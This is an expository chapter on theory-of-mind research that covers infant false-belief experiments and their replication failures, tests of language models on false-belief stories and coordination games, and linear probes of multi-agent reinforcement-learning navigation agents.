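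The result in the last row is the most impressive because neither the toy's real location nor the actor's habit explains it. The toy was in the green box, and the actor had reached into that box before, yet infants looked longer when she reached into it again.

### Two windows and a missing ball

Looking times reflect surprise rather than prediction. *Action anticipation through attribution of false belief by 2-year-olds* (Southgate, Senju and Csibra, 2007) used an eye tracker to test for prediction directly in 25-month-olds.

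An actor sat behind a panel with two windows, each above a box. In two practice trials, she watched a puppet put a ball in one of the boxes. The windows lit up, a chime sounded, and she reached through the window above the ball. In the test, a phone rang and she turned away, and the puppet took the ball out of the scene before she turned back. The windows then lit up again, and the eye tracker recorded which window the child looked at first.

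There were two versions of the test. The ball always went into the left box, then the right box, then away. In the *late* version, the actor turned away after the ball had reached the right box, so she should have looked for it there. In the *early* version, she turned away while the ball was still in the left box, so that was where she should have looked. A child who always looked at the ball's first location would fail the late version, and one who always looked at its last location would fail the early one. (The ape films with King Kong later used the same idea.)

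The results include only 20 of the 36 children tested. Some of the others were left out because they had looked at the wrong window in the second practice trial, so there was no evidence that they were predicting the actor's reaches. Of the 20 included, 17 looked first at the correct window.

### Rules, associations and novelty

Perner and Ted Ruffman proposed two simpler explanations of the 2005 result. One was Perner's rule that people look for a thing where they last saw it, which makes the right prediction in every row of the table above and in both versions of the 2007 test. The other was that infants remember the actor, the toy and a box as a group, and look longer when the actor appears with a different box. This second one does not require infants to expect anything of the actor.

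In a 2014 review of infant studies, Heyes argued for a non-social explanation, that infants look longer at colours, shapes and movements that are new compared with what they have already seen in the experiment, or with what they remember and expect. In the last row of the table, infants looked longer at the familiar reach, which simple novelty cannot explain, so the explanation there has to depend on what infants remember. Memory could also explain the 2007 result. If the phone and the actor's turning head distracted the children, as Heyes thought the opaque blindfold had perhaps done in Senju's study, they would have looked where they had last noticed the ball.

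Besides the goggles test, Heyes suggested a control that replaces the actor with an inanimate object of similar colours and movements.

Other researchers responded to the behaviour rule by varying the kind of mistake. Scott and Baillargeon (2009) tested 18-month-olds with an actor who was mistaken about what an object was, not where it was. They took up Perner and Ruffman's point that psychologists trust the standard test because four-year-olds succeed in many different situations. Buttelmann and colleagues (2014) showed 18-month-olds toy-block boxes that contained blocks. An experimenter then reached for a box that now held a spoon. Whether infants handed her a spoon or a block depended on whether she knew about the change. This tests goals as well as beliefs, which Bennett had argued cannot be separated. The rule about where people search does not cover which object to hand over, although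 a sceptic could add a rule that people who reach for a block box want blocks.

*Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* repeated the 2005 task but had a second person take the actor's place before the final reach. It reports that infants extended their expectation to the newcomer, as if she shared the first person's belief. This result is more awkward for the view that infants track beliefs, because they should then attribute a belief only to the person who holds it. Infants in Buresh and Woodward's experiment did keep one person's choice of toy separate from another's.

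### The replication record

These explanations all take the original results for granted. When other laboratories repeated the experiments, many of the results did not reappear.

Schuwerk and colleagues filmed their own version of the 2007 task and showed the early version to 48 two- and three-year-olds. Only 20 passed the practice trial and looked at a window in the test, and seven of those looked first at the correct one. Six children had looked at the correct window in the second practice trial of all three films they saw, so they were the most likely to have understood what the actor wanted. In the test, five of the six looked at the wrong window, above the ball's last location. A second, preregistered experiment (its plan was published beforehand) failed with 78 children aged 25 months but succeeded with 115 adults.

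Kulke, Reiß and colleagues tried the task in three studies at two laboratories, again without success. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) tested 66 two-year-olds on tasks with four measures. The results for anticipatory looking and for an interaction-based task did not replicate.

Kaltefleiter and colleagues (2022) repeated a different anticipatory-looking task, which had worked with three- and four-year-olds in an earlier study. They tested the same 185 children at ages two, three and four. Overall, the children did no better than chance at any age. They did better than chance when the character should have expected the object to be at its last location, and worse than chance when the character should have expected it elsewhere. Children who looked at the object's last location in both cases would produce these results.

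In their own replications, Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) found some indication that tasks a child could pass just by noticing whether someone knows something replicated better than tasks that required attributing a false belief. If so, toddlers may understand that a person has missed an event without expecting that person to make a particular mistake. Call and Tomasello made the same distinction for chimpanzees.

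### When children do not anticipate at all

*A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) is the closest repetition of the 2007 study. Two of the 2007 authors took part, and the team used the original films, changing only the phone to a bell because toddlers in 2019 might not recognise the old ringtone. The team tested 160 children aged about 25 months, half in Copenhagen and half in Budapest.

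They excluded 70 children, mainly for looking away at important moments. That left 90, whose results appear below with those of two earlier experiments.

| Study | Looked at the correct window in the second practice trial | Correct in the false-belief test |
|---|---|---|
| Southgate and colleagues | 20 of 31 | 17 of 20 |
| Schuwerk and colleagues, first experiment | 21 of 48 | 7 of 20 |
| Kampis and colleagues | 49 of 90 | 22 of 49 |

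In the practice trial, the actor had seen the ball go into the box and had no false belief, so the child had only to expect her to reach for it. In Kampis and colleagues' study, 54% of the children looked at the correct window in this trial, which is about chance. In the false-belief test, 22 of 49 did, also close to chance. The test result is almost no evidence about whether toddlers understand false beliefs, because the practice trial had not shown that these toddlers were predicting the actor's reaches.

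The practice trial was supposed to select children who were making predictions. Suppose that some children anticipated the reach and the rest looked at one window or the other at random. Half of the random lookers would pass by luck, so a pass rate of 49 out of 90 implies about eight true anticipators and 41 lucky guessers. Even if all eight understood the actor's false belief perfectly, the group would be expected to get only about 28 or 29 of the 49 test trials right. Such a group would reach the minimum of 32 needed to pass a standard statistical test only about one time in six.

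The same problem affects the original success. If 31 children look at random, there is about a 15% chance that at least 20 of them will look at the same window, so that result was weak evidence that the practice trial had selected children who were making predictions. Kampis and colleagues suggest that some of the original children may have been exploring the scene or reacting to the lights, and that their success in the test may have been luck.

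Selecting children by a single practice trial can also favour those who habitually look to one side. The correct window in the second practice trial was always the right-hand one, so a child who tended to keep looking at that side would pass, then appear to succeed in the late version and fail in the early one. Kampis and colleagues found some evidence of this. Children who passed spent an average of 54% of their looking time on the correct window in the late version and 33% in the early one. When the researchers also analysed the children who had failed, they found that children tended to keep looking at the side they had chosen in practice.

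A positive control is a case in which the right answer is known in advance, and researchers use it to check that a test can detect what it is meant to detect. A practice trial is a positive control for prediction. Adults can serve as one for false-belief tests because they undoubtedly understand false beliefs. Kampis and colleagues cite a study by Lu Wang and Alan Leslie in which adults' first looks did not follow an actor's false belief when the object remained in its new location. The adults could surely have said where the actor would search, so their eye movements were a poor guide to what they understood.

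### Do the tasks agree with one another?

Kulke and colleagues (2018), in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?*, used the original films to test 119 adults on four well-known anticipatory-looking tasks, including the one from 2007. Only one task, in which the character always had a false belief, reliably reproduced its original result. That effect disappeared when the researchers removed confounds from the task.

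These failures could mean that adults do not track beliefs unless they have a reason to, or that they do track beliefs but look elsewhere. Knowing whether people who do well on one task also do well on the others helps to decide between these explanations.

If several tasks measure the same ability, their scores should correlate, which is called convergent validity. Correlations are especially informative when the tasks look different, because such tasks are less likely to share a confound. According to Kulke and colleagues, spoken false-belief tasks correlate strongly with one another. The four looking tasks did not correlate, and two earlier comparisons of such tasks also found no correlations.

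A missing correlation can also come from noisy measurements. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of task A × reliability of task B),

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people, not chance. If two tasks measure exactly the same ability but each has a reliability of only 0.2, the expected correlation is just 0.2. A study of 100 people would miss a correlation of that size about half the time. Tasks that give each person only one or two trials could easily be this unreliable.

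The tasks may therefore still measure the same ability despite the missing correlations, but until that is shown, success on one looking task cannot be used to support the results of another. A correlation would not be enough to show it, because two tasks would also correlate if some people habitually looked at an object's last location and others did not.

### The defence and the reply

In 2018, Renée Baillargeon, David Buttelmann and Victoria Southgate argued that many of the failed replications had departed from the original procedures, and that a task that does not get children to anticipate an agent's actions cannot show that they do not understand belief. They also pointed to positive results from other methods, including measures of looking time and helping.

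Each point had some merit. Before their own study, Kampis and colleagues counted only one strictly direct replication of the 2007 experiment, and that one had not applied the original practice criterion in its main analysis. Their own results confirmed that the task does not reliably get children to anticipate. But if children's failure on the task is not evidence against early understanding, their earlier success is no longer good evidence for it. Kampis and colleagues, two of whom had run the original experiment, accepted this and concluded that nobody should use the 2007 result as evidence for false-belief attribution at this age. They added that their finding does not extend to other methods, or to other species tested with similar films.

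Diane Poulin-Dubois, Hannes Rakoczy and others replied to the 2018 defence. They agreed with parts of it but thought it underestimated how widespread the failures were, and concluded that it was still an open question whether infants understand false beliefs. Several of the other methods had also failed to replicate, including the interaction task that Dörrenberg and colleagues used.

New methods continue to produce positive results. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, tested which of two helpers toddlers preferred after the toys in two boxes had changed places. One helper opened the box that now held the toy a character wanted, and the other opened the box where it used to be. Toddlers preferred the first helper if both helpers had seen the change, but the second if neither had, even though opening that box did not help the character. Toddlers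 seemed to judge the helpers by what they were trying to do. The finding is attractive because a rule about where people search does not explain why a toddler should like someone for searching there. But toddlers could still prefer whoever opens the box where the helpers last saw the wanted toy, and given the record of the earlier tasks, the result needs independent replication.

### Knowledge and ignorance in 47 laboratories

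Researchers from both sides, including Baillargeon and Rakoczy, then joined ManyBabies 2, a project in which many laboratories run the same experiment. They decided to begin with a simpler question than false belief by testing whether toddlers expect someone who knows where an object is to act differently from someone who does not. A journal approved the design before they collected the main data. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults.

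*Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) includes the full study. Participants watched an animated bear chase a mouse. The mouse ran through a forked tunnel and hid in a box by one of the two exits, and the bear followed. While the bear was out of sight in the tunnel, the researchers recorded which exit the participants looked at. The researchers tested the practice films first, and in a pilot study 68% of toddlers' first looks went to the correct exit.

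In the test films, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. In the knowledge condition, the bear saw where the mouse went. In the ignorance condition, it saw the mouse enter the tunnel but turned away before the mouse came out, so it had no information about either box. If participants took the bear's knowledge into account, they should have looked more at the mouse's exit in the knowledge condition.

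The estimates below, calculated from the published statistical models, give the time spent looking at the exit by the mouse as a share of the time spent looking at both exits.

| | Last practice trial | Bear knows | Bear does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 76% | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 62% | 56% | 66% |

Adults showed the predicted difference, with very strong evidence. Toddlers showed the opposite difference, looking more at the mouse's exit when the bear did not know where the mouse was. Neither age nor performance in the practice trials explained this.

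The knowledge condition was in effect another positive control, because the bear had seen everything and should have gone straight to the mouse. Toddlers looked at the correct exit only slightly more than half the time. They had done better in the practice trials, when the mouse hid once and the bear stayed in view, so the longer story may have been too hard for them to follow. Adults looked back and forth between the bear and the mouse more often when the bear was watching the mouse move. Toddlers mostly kept their eyes on the mouse, so they could easily have missed what the bear saw.

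This helps explain the weak result in the knowledge condition, but not why the looking was stronger when the bear was ignorant. The researchers suggest that toddlers may have lost interest in the knowledge condition because it resembled the practice trials. They also consider a richer explanation, in which toddlers realised that the bear needed help and looked at the mouse's box because they expected the mouse to give a signal. Both explanations are guesses made after seeing the results, and they assume very different levels of understanding.

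When the bear had seen neither hiding place, adults looked mostly at the wrong exit, even though the bear should be equally likely to choose either. They seemed to expect an ignorant bear to choose wrongly. They could have been thinking about what the bear knew, or following a rule such as "a bear that was facing away goes to the wrong side". The experiment shows that the measure can detect an effect of what the bear saw, at least in adults, but it does not distinguish between these explanations.

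The collaboration plans to test adults next with true and false beliefs. It has started a follow-up project for toddlers, and the researchers propose simpler versions of the test in which the bear stays in place and something blocks its view. They also suggest measuring pupil size and looking time after the bear appears, since toddlers might recognise a surprising action even if they do not predict the expected one.

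## Language models answering false-belief stories

Toddlers cannot explain where they expect someone to look, so researchers have to interpret their glances. A language model can answer the question in words. But it learns mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, and that text probably includes descriptions of the Sally-Anne test along with the correct answer. Researchers call it data contamination when a model's training text includes a test or something very like it.

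### A bag of popcorn labelled chocolate

In 2023 Michal Kosinski gave language models false-belief stories in which either an object was moved while a character was away or a container had a misleading label. In one story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that she believes the bag contains chocolate. When the story added that she opened the bag and looked inside, the model gave a 100% probability that she would see popcorn. Kosinski later reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of such tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* recounts his conclusion that either these models had developed a theory of mind or the classic tests do not measure one.

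Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed small details of the same stories. In the best-known version, the bag is clear plastic but still holds popcorn and is still labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, finds it and reads the label. She can see the popcorn, so she should not be fooled, but GPT-3.5 gave a 95% probability that she believes the bag is full of chocolate. The figure was 98% when the bag was opaque but Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

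In the original story, the label is always the right answer, so a model could pass by repeating the label. That rule gives the wrong answer when the bag is clear, because Sam can see the popcorn inside. The clear bag does not test for false belief by itself, though, because Sam's belief is now true and a model that always named the real contents would also pass. A model that answers "chocolate" for the opaque bag and "popcorn" for the clear one can't be following either rule.

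In "Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?", Natalie Shapira and others then tested altered stories more systematically. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got only 18.8% of the transparent-container stories right.

Ullman argued that a few failures like these can outweigh many successes. If a machine answers a hundred problems like 5 × 5 but fails at 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. But a single failure can also result from a small error in the prompt. Ullman first reported that GPT-3.5 also failed a second question about the clear bag, about what Sam loves eating, but the cause turned out to be a stray double space in the story. Without it, the model favoured the correct answer, popcorn.

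### Why the clear container is hard

A model might fail the clear-bag story because it does not understand transparency. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes this explanation, a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag, so it may not work out that people can see what is inside.

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this by adding one missing step at a time. In their stories, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The question is about what Anna wants, and the answer depends on what she believes she has found. They used 14 stories and collected 20 answers to each version.

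| What the story adds | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container after reading the label | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4 strongly tended to choose the label. Explaining that the container was see-through made no difference, but saying that Anna recognised the contents made a large difference. The version about recognising the label shows that this effect did not come merely from adding a sentence.

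Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was failing to make a common-sense inference, that someone who looks into a clear container recognises what is there. This inference is only partly about the physical world, because recognising the ice cream means that Anna knows it is there, which is most of what the model was supposed to infer. GPT-4 could usually infer what she wanted when it was told what she knew, but it often failed to infer what she knew from what she could see. That looks more like difficulty attributing knowledge to her than ignorance about clear containers.

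In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Ullman later accepted, with Jennifer Hu and Felix Sosa, that altered stories can make a test harder in irrelevant ways. In one experiment, people also did worse on the altered stories, although models did worse still. Written stories can also mislead because readers assume that every detail is there for a reason. If a story says that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the clear bag, a reader may suspect that she has to rely on the label. Someone watching the scene wouldn't get that hint. Hu, Sosa and Ullman therefore recommend testing people on the same stories and adding controls for the extra demands.

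They also describe how a model can be right for the wrong reasons. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may say that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually kept there. Another problem is what they call "training away". After researchers publish a failure, a developer may train the model on that example, much as someone might add 213 × 261 to a table of memorised answers. The model then scores better without any change in its method. A later model's success on the story about a clear bag of popcorn is therefore weak evidence. They recommend using open models that do not change after release.

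### What the word "thinks" gives away

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 language models with public weights on 12 scenarios. In one, David puts wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. David is away during the move in half the versions and watches it in the other half, so a model that always names the original location scores 50%. The researchers also varied which location the story mentioned first and which last, since a model might just repeat one of them.

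Only 14 of the 41 models gave answers that depended reliably on whether David had seen the move. The models' average accuracy was 56.4% and the best model's was 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size.

The researchers also tested whether patterns in language could account for people's answers. They used each model's word probabilities to predict what people would say, then added whether David had seen the move as a predictor. This improved the predictions for all 41 models, so people were responding to something the probabilities did not capture. The result shows a limit of these models but does not establish a limit on what a system can learn from text, because the sample left out the strongest commercial models and accuracy was still rising with model size.

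Both people and models were also more likely to name the original location after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David goes to get the wine from the". People often say that someone "thinks" something when that person may be wrong, so the word is a clue that the belief is mistaken. A test that uses only false beliefs and the word "thinks" will therefore make a model look better than it is. The size of this effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the models, which suggests that patterns in language could explain this part of human performance.

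*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) examined OLMo 2 13B, one of the best performers, at different points in its training. After the first main stage, the model did better than chance on false-belief stories when the question used "thinks". It did worse than chance without that word, though later training helped.

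They then asked about Marta, who moved the wine and so always knows where it is. After "Marta thinks", the model favoured the garage, and did so more strongly when David had a false belief, as if she shared his mistake. Ullman had found the same kind of error in GPT-3.5, which gave a 99% probability that a man who had moved a cat to a box thought it was still in the basket. Asking about the person who made the change is a simple control that tests whether a model ties a belief to a particular person.

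OLMo 2 13B could identify where the wine was at the start and at the end, and who had moved it, but not who had first put it in the garage. A model probably could not work out David's belief properly without keeping track of that last fact.

### Fruit in containers and films at a festival

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) compared a model's answers with one another, whereas the controls so far compare them with the correct answers. They reasoned that a theory of mind, even one unlike ours, should be coherent, abstract and consistent. A coherent theory combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically. An abstract one works the same way when the surface details change. In a consistent one, predicting an action from someone's mental states fits with inferring those states from the action.

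In their first setting, Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has a possibly wrong belief about what each container holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. Nine combinations of beliefs, three of desires and nine of actual contents make 243 cases. For each case, the researchers recorded the probability that GPT-4o assigned to Jason opening the box or the basket.

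They compared these predictions with a rule in which Jason goes to the nearest container that he thinks holds something he likes. The actual contents make no difference, because he can't see them. He should cross the room to the basket only if he thinks it holds something he likes and the box doesn't. That is true in four of the 27 combinations of belief and desire, so "box" is the right answer in the other 23, or 85%.

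A model that always answered "box" would therefore score 85% without using any information about Jason's mind. This is the same kind of shortcut as the nearer-target rule in the robot example. The evidence for coherence was that GPT-4o's answers agreed better with the full rule than with "always the box", so it was predicting at least some of the crossings.

The second setting was a film festival. A film starting in five minutes replaced the box, one starting in 90 minutes replaced the basket, and action and romance replaced the fruits. Each case had a counterpart in the other setting, so a model with one general theory should have answered both the same way. In a reversed version of the task, GPT-4o was given Jason's action and asked what he believed or wanted.

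| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

Muchovej and colleagues expected correlations close to 1 and concluded that GPT-4o had no abstract theory, but the figures are harder to interpret than they look.

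With so few crossings, a few mistakes lower the correlation a great deal. If someone applied the right rule in both settings but slipped at random one time in ten, and each answer were a definite choice, the correlation between settings would be only about 0.47. This is a rough guide because GPT-4o's answers were probabilities, but a correlation of 0.48 does not rule out a single theory applied unreliably.

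The settings are not quite equivalent either. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who dislikes romance has to sit through all of an action-romance, so he might sensibly wait for the pure action film. A person who reasoned perfectly but made this exception would have a correlation of about 0.78.

The strong result for beliefs has a possible confound. When GPT-4o had to infer Jason's beliefs, its prompt included what the containers or films really were. A model that treated all of Jason's beliefs as correct would give matching answers in both settings even if it ignored his actions.

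The weak result for desires may be partly due to the design. In five of the 18 combinations of Jason's beliefs and action, he takes the box and would have done so whatever he liked. In another five, he crosses the room even though no desire would explain it. In these cases a model has to rely on its assumptions about people's tastes, and there is no reason these should be the same for fruit and films.

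### Predicting forwards and inferring backwards

The consistency test stays within one setting. Suppose Jason believes that the box holds only apples and the basket only oranges, and he crosses the room. If GPT-4o predicts this crossing only when Jason likes oranges and dislikes apples, then on seeing him cross it should infer that he has those desires. In general,

P(desire | action, belief) ∝ P(action | desire, belief) × P(desire),

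where the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to" and P(desire) is how likely the desire was before Jason acted. The researchers used GPT-4o's own action predictions to calculate what it should infer, then compared this with what it did infer.

Muchovej and colleagues also used a more lenient test, which the model passed if the belief or desire it inferred, when fed back to it, led it to predict the action it had been asked to explain. GPT-4o's scores were not near-perfect on either test in either setting. The researchers concluded that its predictions and inferences were unrelated, which is stronger than the evidence supports. No desire can explain the action in five of the 18 combinations, so if the researchers counted them all, even someone who followed the rule perfectly could score at most 13 out of 18 (72%) on the lenient test for desires.

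It is also unclear whether people would do much better. They answered about one in six of Trott and colleagues' simple stories incorrectly, and the word "thinks" influenced them too. Muchovej and colleagues report no consistency scores for people. They avoided using human answers as the standard because a model might have a coherent theory that differs from ours. That is a good reason not to require human answers, but it doesn't show that a system with a theory of mind must apply it almost perfectly. If people also fell well short of that, the same argument would imply that they lack a theory of mind.

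It would be better to compare GPT-4o's consistency across stories with its own reliability than with human consistency. Even if people were inconsistent too, that would not show that GPT-4o has a theory of mind, since separate rules for fruit and films would also produce low correlations. If its answers correlated at 0.95 when researchers reworded the fruit story but only at 0.48 when they switched to films, it would probably be using different rules for each. If rewording alone lowered the correlation to 0.5, noise would be the simpler explanation.

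The researchers tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. They expected other language models to perform similarly. Newer models have done considerably better on other demanding tests, but those tests do not measure this kind of consistency.

### Choosing the same word without talking

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which two copies of a model must pick the same word from a list without communicating. In one example, the first player is a tailor and the second is a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

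| What the players know | Expected choice |
|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches, which fits both |
| The tailor knows about the surgeon, but not the reverse | Scalpel, because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle, which fits neither |

The professions and words stay the same, so a model that relies only on word associations should not change its answer. Of the 14 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, making the expected choice nearly 100% of the time in the first two conditions. Most of the others made it only 20–30% of the time in the second, often because the tailor didn't account for what the surgeon didn't know. In the third condition, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew.

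That last condition may be a poor test. A tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list could reasonably guess that the other player is a surgeon and choose "stitches". Gemini 3.1 Pro also had an advantage, because the researchers had used it to create the word lists. Since each model played against a copy of itself, it could sometimes succeed by predicting what it would choose in the other player's place. Premack and Woodruff raised the same possibility about Sarah, and pairing different models would help test it. There were only ten scenarios and no human players, so it is hard to say how impressive the scores are.

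Sohail and colleagues compared language models with people in a version of rock-paper-scissors and in the inspection game. In rock-paper-scissors, they replaced the three moves with arbitrary letters, which made it harder for models to rely on what they had read about the game. The computer opponents reasoned at three different depths, so a fixed strategy that beat one might lose to another. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher than people overall and did better as its opponents became more sophisticated, whereas people did slightly worse. In the inspection game, GPT-5 and people earned similar amounts. GPT-5's choices best matched a model of a player who anticipates how the opponent will react. However, simulations of that model switched moves less often than GPT-5 did, so it did not fully describe how GPT-5 played.

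### Arranging for someone to be wrong

In the Sally-Anne test, the child watches Sally acquire a false belief. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could create such beliefs in characters. A model could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but it could not tell them anything. To make Sally think that the marble is in the basket when it is in the box, the model would have to let her see the marble in the basket, send her out and then move it to the box. Harder tasks involved several goals at once, or beliefs about other people's beliefs.

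GPT-5 completed about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform people. The researchers also turned each task into an ordinary story with questions. A model passed a story if it answered every question correctly. The results below are for the 440 tasks involving false beliefs.

| Model | Passed the questions | Produced the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
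| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

The four models scored similarly on the questions, with GPT-5 last. GPT-5's failures on the two versions were also only weakly related. It produced the right beliefs 73% of the time when it failed the questions and 82% of the time when it passed them. A score on written questions was therefore a poor guide to whether a model could use beliefs in planning.

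Slater and colleagues note that the models' success rates varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a hospital. This is weak evidence that the models relied more on associations between words, because GPT-5's success rate varied by about five percentage points, and with 120 tasks in each setting, chance alone could produce a spread of nearly four.

The tasks are new and require many steps, so memorised answers would not help a model much. But the characters do not actually think, and the program updates a character's "belief" only when the character observes a change. A model could succeed by learning that rule and planning around it, which is Perner's rule about where people search, used in reverse. The characters also go wherever the model sends them and have no goals of their own, so the model never has to infer any.

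## Reading teammates' goals from trained navigation agents

Agents trained by reward to work as a team head for particular places by themselves, unlike the characters in Slater and colleagues' tasks, and researchers can record every activation in the networks that control them. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) used these recordings to study agents that had to divide three destinations among themselves. The networks were tiny by current standards, which makes the results easier to interpret.

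### How a linear probe works

Suppose a layer of a network has 128 units, and a researcher wants to know whether their activations reveal which of three landmarks a teammate will go to. A linear probe gives each landmark *k* a score by multiplying every activation *h* by a weight *w* and adding up the results:

score(*k*) = *b*ₖ + *w*ₖ,₁*h*₁ + *w*ₖ,₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₖ,₁₂₈*h*₁₂₈,

where *b*ₖ is a constant. The probe predicts the landmark with the highest score. To train it, the researcher records activations from many episodes together with the right answers, then adjusts the weights until the right landmark usually scores highest. The network itself stays the same. The researcher then tests the probe on episodes left out of its training, since it may have fitted accidents of the training episodes.

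Researchers keep probes simple because a more powerful one could work out the answer itself from raw ingredients such as coordinates. (Control tasks, which use arbitrary labels, measure how much even a simple probe can learn by itself.)

A probe's accuracy means little without comparisons. If a teammate goes to one landmark 90% of the time, a probe can score 90% by always predicting that landmark, so the researcher must either use roughly equal numbers of each answer or compare the probe with that constant guess. A second comparison is with a probe trained on the network's inputs. A hidden layer is computed from the inputs, so it can't contain more information about the teammate than they do. If the probe does better on the hidden layer, the network has put the information into a form that a weighted sum can extract. Neither comparison shows whether the network uses the information.

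### Three agents and three landmarks

In Matiisen and colleagues' task, three agents moved around a flat area with three landmarks. The reward was higher when each landmark had an agent close to it and lower when agents collided, so the agents did best by going to different landmarks. Each agent's network had two hidden layers of 128 units. Its input was 14 numbers giving the agent's velocity and position and the positions of the landmarks and its two teammates. Its output set the agent's acceleration.

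After training the agents, the researchers ran them for 4,000 episodes of 25 time steps. They trained a separate probe for each time step on three quarters of the episodes and tested it on the rest. Each probe used one agent's activations to predict which landmark a teammate would be covering at the end of the episode.

On the first hidden layer, the probes were right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. With 1,000 test episodes, luck would rarely account for more than about three percentage points. Accuracy was lower on the second hidden layer and on the raw inputs, and close to chance on the outputs. An acceleration to the left doesn't identify a landmark unless you know where the landmarks are, so the result for the outputs doesn't mean that the agent ignored its teammates.

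Matiisen and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to make information about its teammates' goals more explicit. But the improvement over the inputs could also come from a nearest-landmark rule. The squared distance between a landmark at (*x*₁, *y*₁) and a teammate at (*x*₂, *y*₂) is

(*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)²,

which involves squares and products of the input numbers. A linear probe on the inputs cannot calculate these, so it cannot apply the rule. A hidden layer that computed distances would make the rule easy to read off, and the agents had good reason to compute distances because their reward depended on them. Even an untrained network with random connections mixes its inputs in ways that might help a probe. The researchers did not test an untrained network, or report how often a teammate simply went to the landmark nearest to it.

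### When a constant guess looks like success

The probes had done even better on agents from the first training scheme, but this was because those agents had always trained with the same two teammates and had developed favourite landmarks. In one training run, the team covered all three landmarks in 48% of episodes. The first agent took landmark 1 in 74% of those episodes, the second took landmark 2 in 75%, and the third took landmark 3 in 99%.

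A probe that always named each agent's favourite destination would have been right in 74%, 75% and 99% of those episodes, which is better than the 50–70% reported after the researchers dealt with the problem. There was also very little to learn about where the third agent would go, because the uncertainty was only about 0.08 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for three equally likely destinations.

To remove the favourites, Matiisen and colleagues trained new agents and shuffled their order at the start of each episode. In the first scheme, an agent always received its teammates' positions in the same order, so each pair of inputs always belonged to the same teammate. After shuffling, a pair could belong to either teammate, and an agent could no longer rely on the teammate in a given pair always going to landmark 3. The 50–70% figure comes from these shuffled agents. A probe trained on random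 noise can only learn which answer is most common, and it scored close to 33%, so the destinations must have been fairly evenly balanced.

### Intention or layout

When the destinations are balanced, a probe can't beat chance by always guessing the same one, but it could still do so by using the agents' positions. The probes did better than chance even at the first time step, before the teammates could show where they were going, when only the layout could give any information about their destinations. Accuracy then rose during the episode, as one would expect if the agents were getting closer to their landmarks.

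The networks had no memory, and their inputs did not include the teammates' velocities. If a teammate is slightly nearer to landmark 1 but has been moving steadily towards landmark 2, a person watching would expect it to go to landmark 2. But the network's 14 inputs at that moment would be the same whichever way the teammate was moving, so its activations and the probe's prediction would be the same too. The network can therefore represent at most the teammate's likely destination given the present layout.

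The task may require no more than a good guess from the layout. The teammates' networks, like the observing agent's, had no memory, so their choices depended heavily on the layout, and guessing from it would help an agent avoid a landmark that someone else was about to take. Matiisen and colleagues acknowledge that one could call their result a far cry from reading intentions, but regard it as a necessary building block. Attributing an intention improves on a guess from the layout only when two teammates in the same position would go to different places. An experimenter could create such cases by assigning each teammate a landmark at random, and could give the observing agent a memory or its teammates' velocities. If a probe could still predict a teammate's destination when the layout was the same, it would be detecting something the agent had learned from that teammate's behaviour.

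### Partners that always go to the same landmark

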